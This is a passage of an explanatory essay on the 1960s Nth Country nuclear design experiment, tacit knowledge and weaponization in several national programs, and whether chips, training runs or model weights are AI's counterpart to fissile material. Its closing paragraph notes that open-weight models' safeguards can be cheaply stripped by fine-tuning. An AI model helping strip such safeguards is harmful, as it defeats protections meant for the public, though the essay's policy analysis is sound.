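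The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), the magazine article that made the experiment widely known, describes Dobson and Selden as having "no nuclear knowledge", which is a slight exaggeration. Dobson had taught himself a fair amount of nuclear physics for his thesis and knew in outline the two ways of setting off a bomb. Selden had taken a one-semester course from a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, though he could not remember hearing of one of the two methods. They lacked training in the subjects that matter most to a bomb designer, such as the behavior of shock waves and the movement of neutrons through materials.

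Livermore, which ran the experiment, belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, although people often describe the experiment as a military project. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, corrected a newspaper that had credited it to the US Army.

### From May 1964 to April 1967

The work began in the library, where Selden looked up plutonium, uranium, high explosives and nuclear physics and stumbled from one publication to the next, according to an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Dobson said that such reading greatly reduced the preliminary experiments a designer would need.

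In their final report, the designers divided their progress into three phases. In the first, they grasped the basic ideas, at about the level of a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, a private research group. In the second, they put numbers to those ideas, and by December 1965 they had a complete design. In the third, they learned to calculate in much more detail how such a bomb would behave, and revised the design accordingly.

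They did not notice the third phase beginning. In the autumn of 1965, they believed that a few more calculations would let them finish in "a month or two". They completed the first version of the final design in April 1966 and submitted it as final in September. They later wrote that they would have handed in the second-phase design if they had known how long it would take to gain the extra understanding. The time needed for a design depends heavily on how sure the designers want to be.

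The full report followed in December 1966, and the designers made their last corrections in March 1967. On April 10 the laboratory "tested" the bomb by telling them to assume a test had taken place and giving them results. The committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

Frank put the total effort at three person-years, which is consistent with the designers' own breakdown. In the first eighteen months, Dobson worked about quarter time, Pipkorn worked half time, and Selden worked full time for the last six of those months, for a total of roughly 1.6 person-years. In 1966 Selden worked full time and Dobson half time, which adds 1.5 person-years.

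Frank later said that almost half of this effort had gone into the final report and other documentation (*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). The designers had earlier estimated that the final report alone took about half a person-year, but they warned against subtracting all of it, since writing had clarified their thinking. The design itself probably took between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

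They took 31 months, mostly part-time, from start to final report. That is much less time than the intelligence agencies estimated West Germany, India, Italy or Japan would need for an entire program, but more than the one to two years estimated for Canada. A Canadian government in a hurry would have assigned more than three people to the design. But because Canada already had a large nuclear research program, even a paper design could have been the slowest step there if nobody had started it early.

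### Why they chose the harder bomb

The Hiroshima bomb was a "gun" design, which fired pieces of uranium together. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. By December 1964, Dobson and Pipkorn had chosen implosion, the harder of the two to design.

Their reasons were partly economic. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury Department" had told them that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material. They thought uranium-235 and plutonium would cost about the same to make, but that plutonium had a long-term advantage because a country has to learn to build reactors to make it. A gun design does not work with plutonium, so choosing plutonium also determined the method.

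They also thought implosion had more potential for later improvement, and they admitted they found it the more sophisticated and appealing problem. They wrote that they could have submitted a uranium gun design much sooner, and gave two main reasons, both of which the Department of Energy's censors removed.

Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were unconvinced by this reasoning. They pointed out that a government might care more about a quick result than an interesting problem, and would be unlikely to ask its bomb designers to plan the national economy.

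This criticism of the designers' motives is fair, but their choice was more realistic than Eby and Germain allowed. American intelligence also expected a small program to use plutonium. Both estimates based their cheapest program on plutonium alone, and the 1963 estimate called the plutonium route a "well marked trail". A country that chose a gun design in 1964 would still have needed an enormous diffusion plant.

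Cheap centrifuges have since weakened that argument. A state that can enrich uranium could choose the simpler bomb, so the experiment's figure of three person-years is probably an overestimate of the design effort it would need.

### Did the design work?

Frank's preface to the 1967 report sums up the results in two conclusions and adds a third about costs, but the censors removed all three. They also withheld the bibliography, nearly all the design details and most of the laboratory's assessment of the design.

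The remaining parts of Eby and Germain's review are discouraging. The laboratory ran calculations with computer codes that the designers did not have, and the results disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. In one passage, the reviewers considered confidence in the expected yield unwarranted.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, used this report to argue that there was no evidence of success. Nothing in the uncensored text implied that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. He thought it unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

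In the State Department memo *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (Fulton, 1967), Robert Fulton, who had heard the designers' briefing, told a colleague that they had achieved a "workable" design. The 1969 report by Dobson and colleagues includes Frank's introduction to the briefings, in which he told audiences that they could repeat two facts outside the room: that the experiment had used only unclassified sources, and that it had succeeded. The National Security Archive posted both documents in January 2025.

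So the laboratory considered the design a success at the time. Fulton's memo adds little independent support, since he was passing on what Livermore had told him. But Livermore was well placed to judge because, as Wellerstein notes, American designers had calibrated their equations against real nuclear explosions, which the three physicists could not do.

It is much less clear how powerful the bomb would have been. The usual comparison with Hiroshima comes from interviews Dobson gave more than thirty years later. He recalled that after the last briefing Frank told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and that its force would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so the same order of magnitude, taken literally, could mean anything from about 5 to nearly 50 kilotons.

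Wellerstein suspects that the real figure was a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. Burr wrote that the device would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which is more than Dobson remembered hearing.

Frank's verdict and the reviewers' doubts are compatible if the bomb would have exploded with useful force but not with the force its designers predicted. This seems the most likely reading of the surviving text. Such a bomb would have met the experiment's goal, since nobody had set a minimum yield.

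### What the plutonium would have cost

In an appendix to the 1967 report, C. R. Henry estimated what an Nth country would have to spend on its factories. He imagined a plant that could make five to ten weapons a year. He kept its cost down by placing it inside an existing munitions site and buying whatever the world market could supply.

Henry estimated the cost of the plutonium separately. He thought a reactor and processing plants able to produce about 50 kg a year would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, including fuel and wages for several hundred people. The $60 million is a rough figure. One of his sources gave $30–45 million for a reactor a fifth as powerful and $95–135 million for one twice as powerful.

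Henry called the plutonium the major expense of the weapon. He also expected its production to be the "pacing process", the step that limits how fast weapons can be made, so the weapon plant would usually need to run only one shift a day. But he was describing a program already in operation, in which the weapon makers wait for each new batch of plutonium. He didn't estimate how long the plutonium plant or the weapon plant would take to build, so his appendix doesn't show which one would delay the first bomb.

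It also doesn't show how much more expensive the plutonium was than the weapon plant, because the censors removed the plant's cost. The only remaining evidence is the plant's staff of about 400, which suggests that it was a substantial operation too.

The intelligence estimates are more useful here because their cost figures survive.

| Estimate | Weapons per year | Making the material ($ million) | Weapon research and fabrication ($ million) | General research and test facilities ($ million) |
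|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, 1961 | 1–2 | 50–75 | not separate | 100 |
| CIA, 1963 | 1–2 | 40–50 | 30–40 | 70–90 |
| Henry, 1967 | 5–10 | 60, plus 10 a year | removed | not given |

In the 1963 estimate, the material costs only about 1.3 times as much as the weapon work, using the midpoint of each cost range. For the Manhattan Project the ratio was about 21, partly because that program was much larger. The largest item in the 1963 estimate was basic research facilities, which it does not divide between material and weapons.

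These are round numbers for an imaginary country, and the agencies said in 1961 that such costs could not be estimated precisely. But the numbers are a reason not to assume that material always takes up most of the budget. For a country that wanted only one or two bombs a year, the agencies' estimates are stronger evidence that material would determine how quickly it got them than that material would account for most of the cost.

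### How much the experiment can prove

The experiment measured, at most, how long one team needed for a paper design. Its fabrication rule left out most of what T_design includes, such as developing and testing the non-nuclear parts. Livermore also excluded making fissile material from the start, so there was nothing to compare the design time with. The experiment therefore could not have shown that fissile material, not know-how, was the limiting factor, although *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) concluded that it had. The evidence that material takes longer comes from elsewhere, including the intelligence estimates that preceded the experiment.

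The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that secrecy about bomb physics will not hold back a competent country for long, though it tested only one team, and an unusually good one. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore selected strictly, and he placed the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Needing physicists that good would be a serious obstacle for a country with a dozen physicists but a minor one for a country with several hundred, and many of the agencies' candidate countries probably had that many.

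A bigger problem is that senior staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory stood in for the Nth country's technicians and experimenters. When the designers asked for a calculation or an experimental result, people who knew the field gave them an answer. A real country would have had to do the work itself, sometimes badly, and might not have noticed its mistakes.

Working inside Livermore may have helped in smaller ways. The designers kept a list of possible leaks. Once, a secretary rushed to collect the notices for a colleague's seminar because someone had handed them out before they were declassified. The designers learned from this that the subject mattered to the laboratory. They didn't think they had learned much this way, and Selden expected a real Nth country to find out more about what went on at Livermore than they had.

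Other conditions slowed them down. They spent much time wording requests and puzzling over the replies, and early on they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. Frank noted that they never had to explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of colleagues, which he considered a vital part of design work. They also had no chance to correct the design as others built it. An actual team would have had both advantages, so it isn't obvious that the experiment was easier overall than the real task.

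The designers said they also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. General Groves testified in 1945 that the big secret was the fact "that the thing went off". This knowledge matters when comparing the three designers with the scientists at Los Alamos, but it doesn't change what the experiment implies about later countries, because they all have it too.

The result also did not extend to thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear bomb without one. They said further study might change their minds, since they had once felt much the same about fission.

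The three physicists had to convince only themselves and a committee. A government might have been harder to satisfy, even about the fission bomb. In 1961 the intelligence agencies thought that an untested weapon of original design would be of uncertain reliability, and that a country was highly unlikely to stockpile one. In a real program, a workforce like the 400 people in Henry's weapon plant would also have had to build the weapon from the drawings, and the experiment did not test whether such a workforce could.

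## Is a paper design enough to build a weapon?

James Frank, who helped run the Nth Country Experiment, doubted that a paper design was worth much by itself. Introducing the Livermore briefings, he recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the atomic bomb had a secret that a spy could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen official blueprints "might indeed convey some basic facts about fission weapons", but said most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive takes this as a remark about tacit knowledge.

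If Frank was right, a country with a good design could still need years for weaponization, possibly longer than it needs to make the fissile material.

### Why designers think drawings are not enough

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing and building nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. MacKenzie reprinted the article as a chapter in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

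Their first evidence is that the Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because, he said, producing the plutonium was the only difficulty. In May 1942 Oppenheimer wrote that three experienced men, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

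Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos. Much of the rest came from engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. They also had to abandon their first plutonium design in July 1944, when they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied.

Oppenheimer's guess looks better after the Livermore experiment, in which three physicists produced a design. He was estimating the theoretical work, which is roughly what the experiment tested. Most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos were doing work that neither covered.

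MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said that even these left out important physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgment to decide which results to trust, and newcomers learned that judgment by working beside experienced designers. They thought a recruit with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job properly. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't.

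Manufacturing needed judgment too. When a part had a scratch or a nick, the production plant often had to ask a designer whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Some of these people had a reason to stress judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and said that judgment developed through testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge, though the specialists might have preferred to say that their programs were enough.

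A more serious problem is that nearly all the designers had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error. A country's first bomb can be bulky and leave more room for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the need for judgment is more disputable for such a bomb. The interviews are good evidence about what it takes to maintain an American arsenal, but weaker evidence about what Pakistan or Iraq needed.

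### What happened when countries tried to copy

The early programs are more useful evidence because they were building first bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy the bomb, which took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

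Britain had more than a description to work from, since over twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos and some of them wrote a manual from memory. The British still took five years to build a bomb. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and bombs. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. They also changed the design, so their bomb was not an exact copy of the American one.

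Livermore's first two tests failed, even though the laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to the files at Los Alamos. But its designers had deliberately tried something new, so those failures are little evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every foreign program's first test worked, and they admit that this counts against their argument. If success depended mainly on skills that people can learn only from earlier bomb makers, some of those tests should have failed.

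The length of the programs is also hard to interpret because every country had to make its own material while it worked on the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi say there is no way of knowing how long the weapon alone would have taken. In the last year before their 1952 test, the British were still solving problems with the weapon's parts and worrying about the supply of plutonium. Their five years measure T, the time for the whole project, rather than T_design.

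### The uninvention thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to a common claim. If part of the necessary skill exists only in people, it disappears when they die without training successors, and a break of about two generations might be enough for that to happen. The textbooks and drawings would survive, but a country that wanted new weapons would have to recover much of the craft by trial and error.

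Mackenzie and Spinardi hedged this claim a good deal. Later builders would at least know that the bomb works. They could learn some of the skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and a group satisfied with a crude bomb might be able to skip much of the engineering. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that South Africa had done this to some extent.

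They also thought that disarmament would still require control of fissile material. The loss of skills would slow a country that wanted to rearm and give others more time to notice. The delay would be longest if the country also had to make new material. Fissile material therefore remains an important obstacle even under the uninvention thesis.

They warned that a test ban could cause some of the same loss by accident. Designers remembered that during a moratorium that began in 1958, the laboratories came to rely more on their computer programs and grew more confident in the results, while some senior people left.

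The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and still maintains its arsenal. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), described how its laboratories rebuilt confidence in their expertise without testing, relying much more on simulation. This suggests revising the original thesis, since expertise can shift to a new basis rather than die out. But the laboratories kept their staff and budgets throughout, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if a country closed its laboratories. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

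### Does missing skill delay the bomb?

The historian Michael Dennis accepts most of this history but draws a milder conclusion. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A program without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

Whether that delays the first bomb depends on how long the material takes. The hypothetical program in the first section needs eight years for material, three for design and one for assembly. A shortage of skilled people could double the design time to six years, but the design would still be done while the material was being produced, and the bomb would still be finished in year nine. The need for tacit knowledge can make weaponization expensive and frustrating without making it the step that determines when the bomb is ready.

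A lack of practical skill also slows the production of material. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran lost a significant number of its early centrifuges because they became unbalanced and broke apart. Engineers eventually discovered that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. This happened even though Iran had plenty of documents about centrifuges. Khan's other customers had similar trouble. A lack of practical skill therefore adds time both to producing the material and to building the weapon, and it isn't obvious which it delays more.

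Countries can also train people. After 1991, the United States paid for projects to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. According to Carrigan, the feared exodus to rogue states never happened, and successful programs have almost always relied on their own citizens. Many of these programs sent their first generation of nuclear scientists abroad to study. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Most of this training was officially for civilian nuclear work, so it probably helped more with making fissile material than with making weapons.

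Over time, machines replace some of the skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once required an especially gifted technician and is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought Iraq showed the limits of this, because it bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies but didn't have enough people who knew how to use it.

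### Hymans on management

The political scientist Jacques Hymans has a different explanation for slow programs. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he notes that all seven countries that started dedicated weapons programs before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years, even though the later programs had better equipment and far more published information.

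Hymans blames poor management. Many of the later programs belonged to states with weak institutions, where political leaders interfered in technical work and scientists lost the independence and motivation to do it well. Iraq is one of his main examples. Kemp reached a similar view by studying the history of centrifuges.

Management is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the later programs also had to work in secret and get around export controls, which most of the earlier ones did not. But Britain and Iraq both lacked some of the necessary skills, and Britain acquired them within five years. Hymans's argument accounts for that, while a lack of tacit knowledge does not.

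Bad management affects both enrichment and weapon design, so it can explain why a program takes so long but not which step delays it most.

### Five programs compared

The dates of individual programs are a better test, because they sometimes reveal which part was waiting for the other.

| Country | When it had material | How far the weapon had got by then | What delayed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
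| Pakistan | Reportedly 1982, as a gift from China | It had a proven Chinese design but could not yet build it | Several years of learning to make the weapon |
| South Africa | 1978–79, from its own plant | A device without its uranium was ready in 1977 | Enrichment; it later gave up its weapons by choice |
| Iraq | Never enough for one bomb | At least five designs by 1991, none final | Israeli bombing in 1981, a lack of skilled people, the 1991 war |
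| Libya | Never | Design documents from 2001–02, apparently unused | An unfinished enrichment program, which it abandoned in 2003 |
| Iran | Large stock of 60 percent uranium by June 2025; no confirmed weapons-grade uranium | An organized weapons program until 2003; later progress unclear | The 2003 halt, then air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |

South Africa is the clearest case of a weapons program that had to wait for fissile material. In *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994), David Albright, who studies secret nuclear programs, reported that the country had assembled a device by August 1977 but had no highly enriched uranium to put in it. Its enrichment plant supplied the first of this uranium in 1978 and enough for a weapon in 1979. South Africa had kept T_design short by choosing the simpler gun design, which Dobson and Pipkorn turned down at Livermore.

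Pakistan's experience, however, suggests that a design is not enough to build a weapon quickly, even with the fissile material in hand. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's program. American officials told reporters that Pakistan took several years to master the weapon, and one commented that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

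This is the best evidence among the five that weaponization can be the step that holds up a weapons program, and that tacit knowledge can be the reason. It rests on news reports and unnamed officials, but Albright and Hinderstein (2006) say in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that documents later found in Libya confirmed the reports of Chinese help.

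Iraq's program began in the mid-1970s. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which probably cut off the plutonium route and left the slower uranium one. By 1991 Iraq's designers had improved their plans several times without settling on one, and its plants had not enriched enough uranium for a single weapon. Neither the design nor the material was close to finished, so it is hard to say which would have taken longer. In October 1990 a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraq a weapon design and help with enrichment. The Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the war began before anything came of it.

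People cite Libya to show that a country can buy nearly everything and still have no bomb. Libya bought 20 assembled centrifuges from Khan's network in 1997, then parts for more, and later ordered 10,000 of an advanced type, which came to about a million components. It also bought equipment for a workshop to make its own centrifuges. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents covering most of a tested Chinese warhead.

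American and British intelligence agencies intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003, and Libya renounced the program that December. Libya had not received enough parts to assemble even one complete centrifuge of the advanced type. Albright and Hinderstein think it could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what the country bought.

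Libya told inspectors that it had done nothing with the weapon documents and had not checked whether they were any good. It therefore never tested how much a blueprint helps a country build a weapon. Its record does show that a country can buy enrichment equipment and still be far from having a working plant. Without such a plant, the drawings were of no immediate use to Libya.

### Iran in late 2026

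Of the five countries, only Iran has a program that is still unresolved. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attack began. The agency cannot establish how much is left or where it is.

The 12-day campaign by Israel and the United States wrecked most of Iran's known enrichment capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that started on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025.

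The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant that its inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing of Iran began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. According to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

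The stock matters because it needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 98 percent of the separative work needed to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, by the calculation used earlier. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran says its program is peaceful.

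Estimates of how long a weapon would take are much less exact. In August 2026, *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני*, on the Israeli news site ynet, reported that experts thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. It also reported that American intelligence thought the uranium at Isfahan was still accessible. If the experts meant a finished weapon, weaponization would also have to take less than a year, whereas General Cartwright estimated in 2010 that the whole job would take three to five years.

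The estimate of how long it takes to build a bomb may depend on the kind of weapon. ynetnews' *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that Iran's Supreme Leader wants a warhead that fits on a long-range missile. Making one is harder than making a crude device that a truck could carry, so a single estimate could be about right for the crude device and far too short for the warhead.

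Nobody outside Iran can say with much confidence how many people there still have the tacit knowledge needed to build a weapon, which also adds to the uncertainty. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran's organized weapons program ended in 2003, so people who worked on it have had more than twenty years to retire or forget. Israel also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Dennis noted that Iran appeared to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach some of the necessary skills, which suggests it knew that documents were not enough.

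If Iran can recover the uranium and still has a small working enrichment plant, its bottleneck is probably now weaponization. If it lacks either one, the bottleneck is again fissile material. It is hard to know which is true until inspectors return.

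## What in AI would correspond to fissile material?

Writers have proposed computing chips, the training run that produces a model, and the finished weights as AI's equivalent of fissile material. A control policy depends heavily on which one it treats as the scarce material, because a government would guard a chip factory, a data center and a computer file in very different ways.

### The candidates

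Hatz's review of the analogy found that chips are the most common choice. Klyman and Piliero (2024) give the reasoning in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Both technologies require physical inputs: enriched uranium or reprocessed plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for training or running an advanced model. Klyman and Piliero think the important similarities end there.

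Strictly, they pair chips with enrichment and reprocessing, not with uranium or plutonium. A chip is more like a centrifuge because it does the work without being used up, and its owner can then use it for something else. On this reading, training corresponds to enrichment, one chip-hour to a separative work unit, and the weights to the enriched uranium.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to treating the training run as the equivalent of fissile material. Its argument assumes that AI will keep improving mainly because developers use more computing power. If so, frontier development will still need huge, expensive and visible infrastructure, and international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies.

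In *Safety is not Enough*, Argüello (2025) calls model weights "the fissile core" of AI. Irma Argüello, who chairs the Buenos Aires nuclear security foundation NPSGLOBAL, accepts the usual view that fissile material matters more than blueprints. But she adds that weights, unlike fissile material, are neither scarce nor hard to copy.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues for dropping the nuclear comparison because it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These may be good reasons not to build an AI version of the IAEA, but they don't settle which step in making an agent is the hardest.

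### How well each candidate fits

Governments can control fissile material because of a handful of physical and economic properties. The candidates share them unevenly.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Training run | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, though centrifuges have cut it | High | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A full training run for the first copy, almost nothing for the next |
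| Scarcity | Few states make it | Very few makers, many owners | A handful of developers at the frontier | Ends with release or theft |
| Large visible plants | Reactors and diffusion plants, yes; centrifuge plants, much less | Yes | Yes, for weeks or months | No |
| Countable | Yes, by weight | Yes, but smuggling undermines the count | Partly, in chip-hours | No |
| Used up | Yes, in an explosion | No, but chips age | Yes, since nobody can reuse a spent chip-hour | No |
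| Hard to copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with shortcuts | No |

The production of new chips should be easier to control than the production of centrifuge parts used to make fissile material, because fewer companies are involved. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

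Keeping track of chips after they leave the factory is harder. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. Chips are discrete objects that inspectors could count, but the figure suggests that nobody was tracking them very carefully.

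Training is easy to detect by nuclear standards. On the same assumption, a cluster of 50,000 chips draws about 75 megawatts, while the small centrifuge plant that Kemp described would run on one diesel generator. In this respect, frontier AI in 2026 is more like the gaseous-diffusion plants of the 1940s than like centrifuges. Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a foreign site can do. According to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

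However, seeing a data center doesn't reveal what it is used for. An enrichment plant only enriches uranium, and inspectors can check to what level. The chips in a data center may be used to train a frontier model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks the same from outside.

The weights fail nearly every test in the table, but they are the closest match to fissile material in function, because whoever holds them no longer needs to train the model. Chips pass most of the tests but correspond to centrifuges. Nothing in AI both passes the tests and matches fissile material in function, which is the main reason writers pick different candidates.

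### What training costs and who can pay for it

The *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 90 days:

50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run costs $270 million. This leaves out salaries, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before the final run. Using twice as many chips for twice as long would cost over $1 billion.

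Developers rarely publish the cost of a single model, and a company's total spending is a better guide to whether it can afford one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more.

Only a few companies lead in AI. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights stay private. Epoch AI estimates, as reported by the podcast site PodRocket, that Google has about 25 percent of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11 percent each, and Anthropic 6 percent, which together is just over half.

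Klyman and Piliero describe the industry as diffuse, with tens of firms and countries taking part. They note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. People disagree about how diffuse the industry is mostly because they count different things. Dozens of organizations can train a useful model, but perhaps four to ten can train one of the best, which is about the number of states with nuclear weapons (nine). The smaller number is the relevant one for the nuclear comparison, as long as the best models can do important things that the others can't.

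### Do chips hold followers back?

China is the best place to look for an answer, because the United States has been trying to limit its supply of AI chips. American rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could still rent them in data centers elsewhere. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

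Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned chips and had used others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's boss disagreed.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced chips in foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Cornelißen gives the threshold as about 750 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, or 330 of the newer B200s. With 750 chips, the 108 million chip-hours in the example above would take more than 16 years.

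If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date.

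These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and the doubling is a forecast of what would happen under a complete cut-off, which has not occurred. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data center with Chinese chips. The same insiders blame the delay partly on the chip shortage and partly on American companies making their models harder to copy.

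Bigger Chinese companies are slowing down too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who attributes the slowdown to the American controls. The evidence of delays is somewhat firmer here than in the reports about Moonshot, because the companies announced them themselves.

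The evidence suggests that chip controls, like export controls on centrifuges, add to T_material without making it infinite. But a centrifuge program that lost its suppliers had to build its own machines, whereas an AI developer short of chips can also get part of the way by borrowing from a finished model.

### Three ways to get weights without training them

Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied. If a developer publishes its weights or someone steals them, other people can use the model and the developer still has it. Others can also partly reproduce a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. A country that steals plutonium leaves its neighbor with less, and it can't produce plutonium by studying its neighbor's.

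Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way for them to spread. Argüello points out that once the weights are online, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, force an update or shut it down. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. An open release therefore passes on the model's abilities more reliably than its safeguards.

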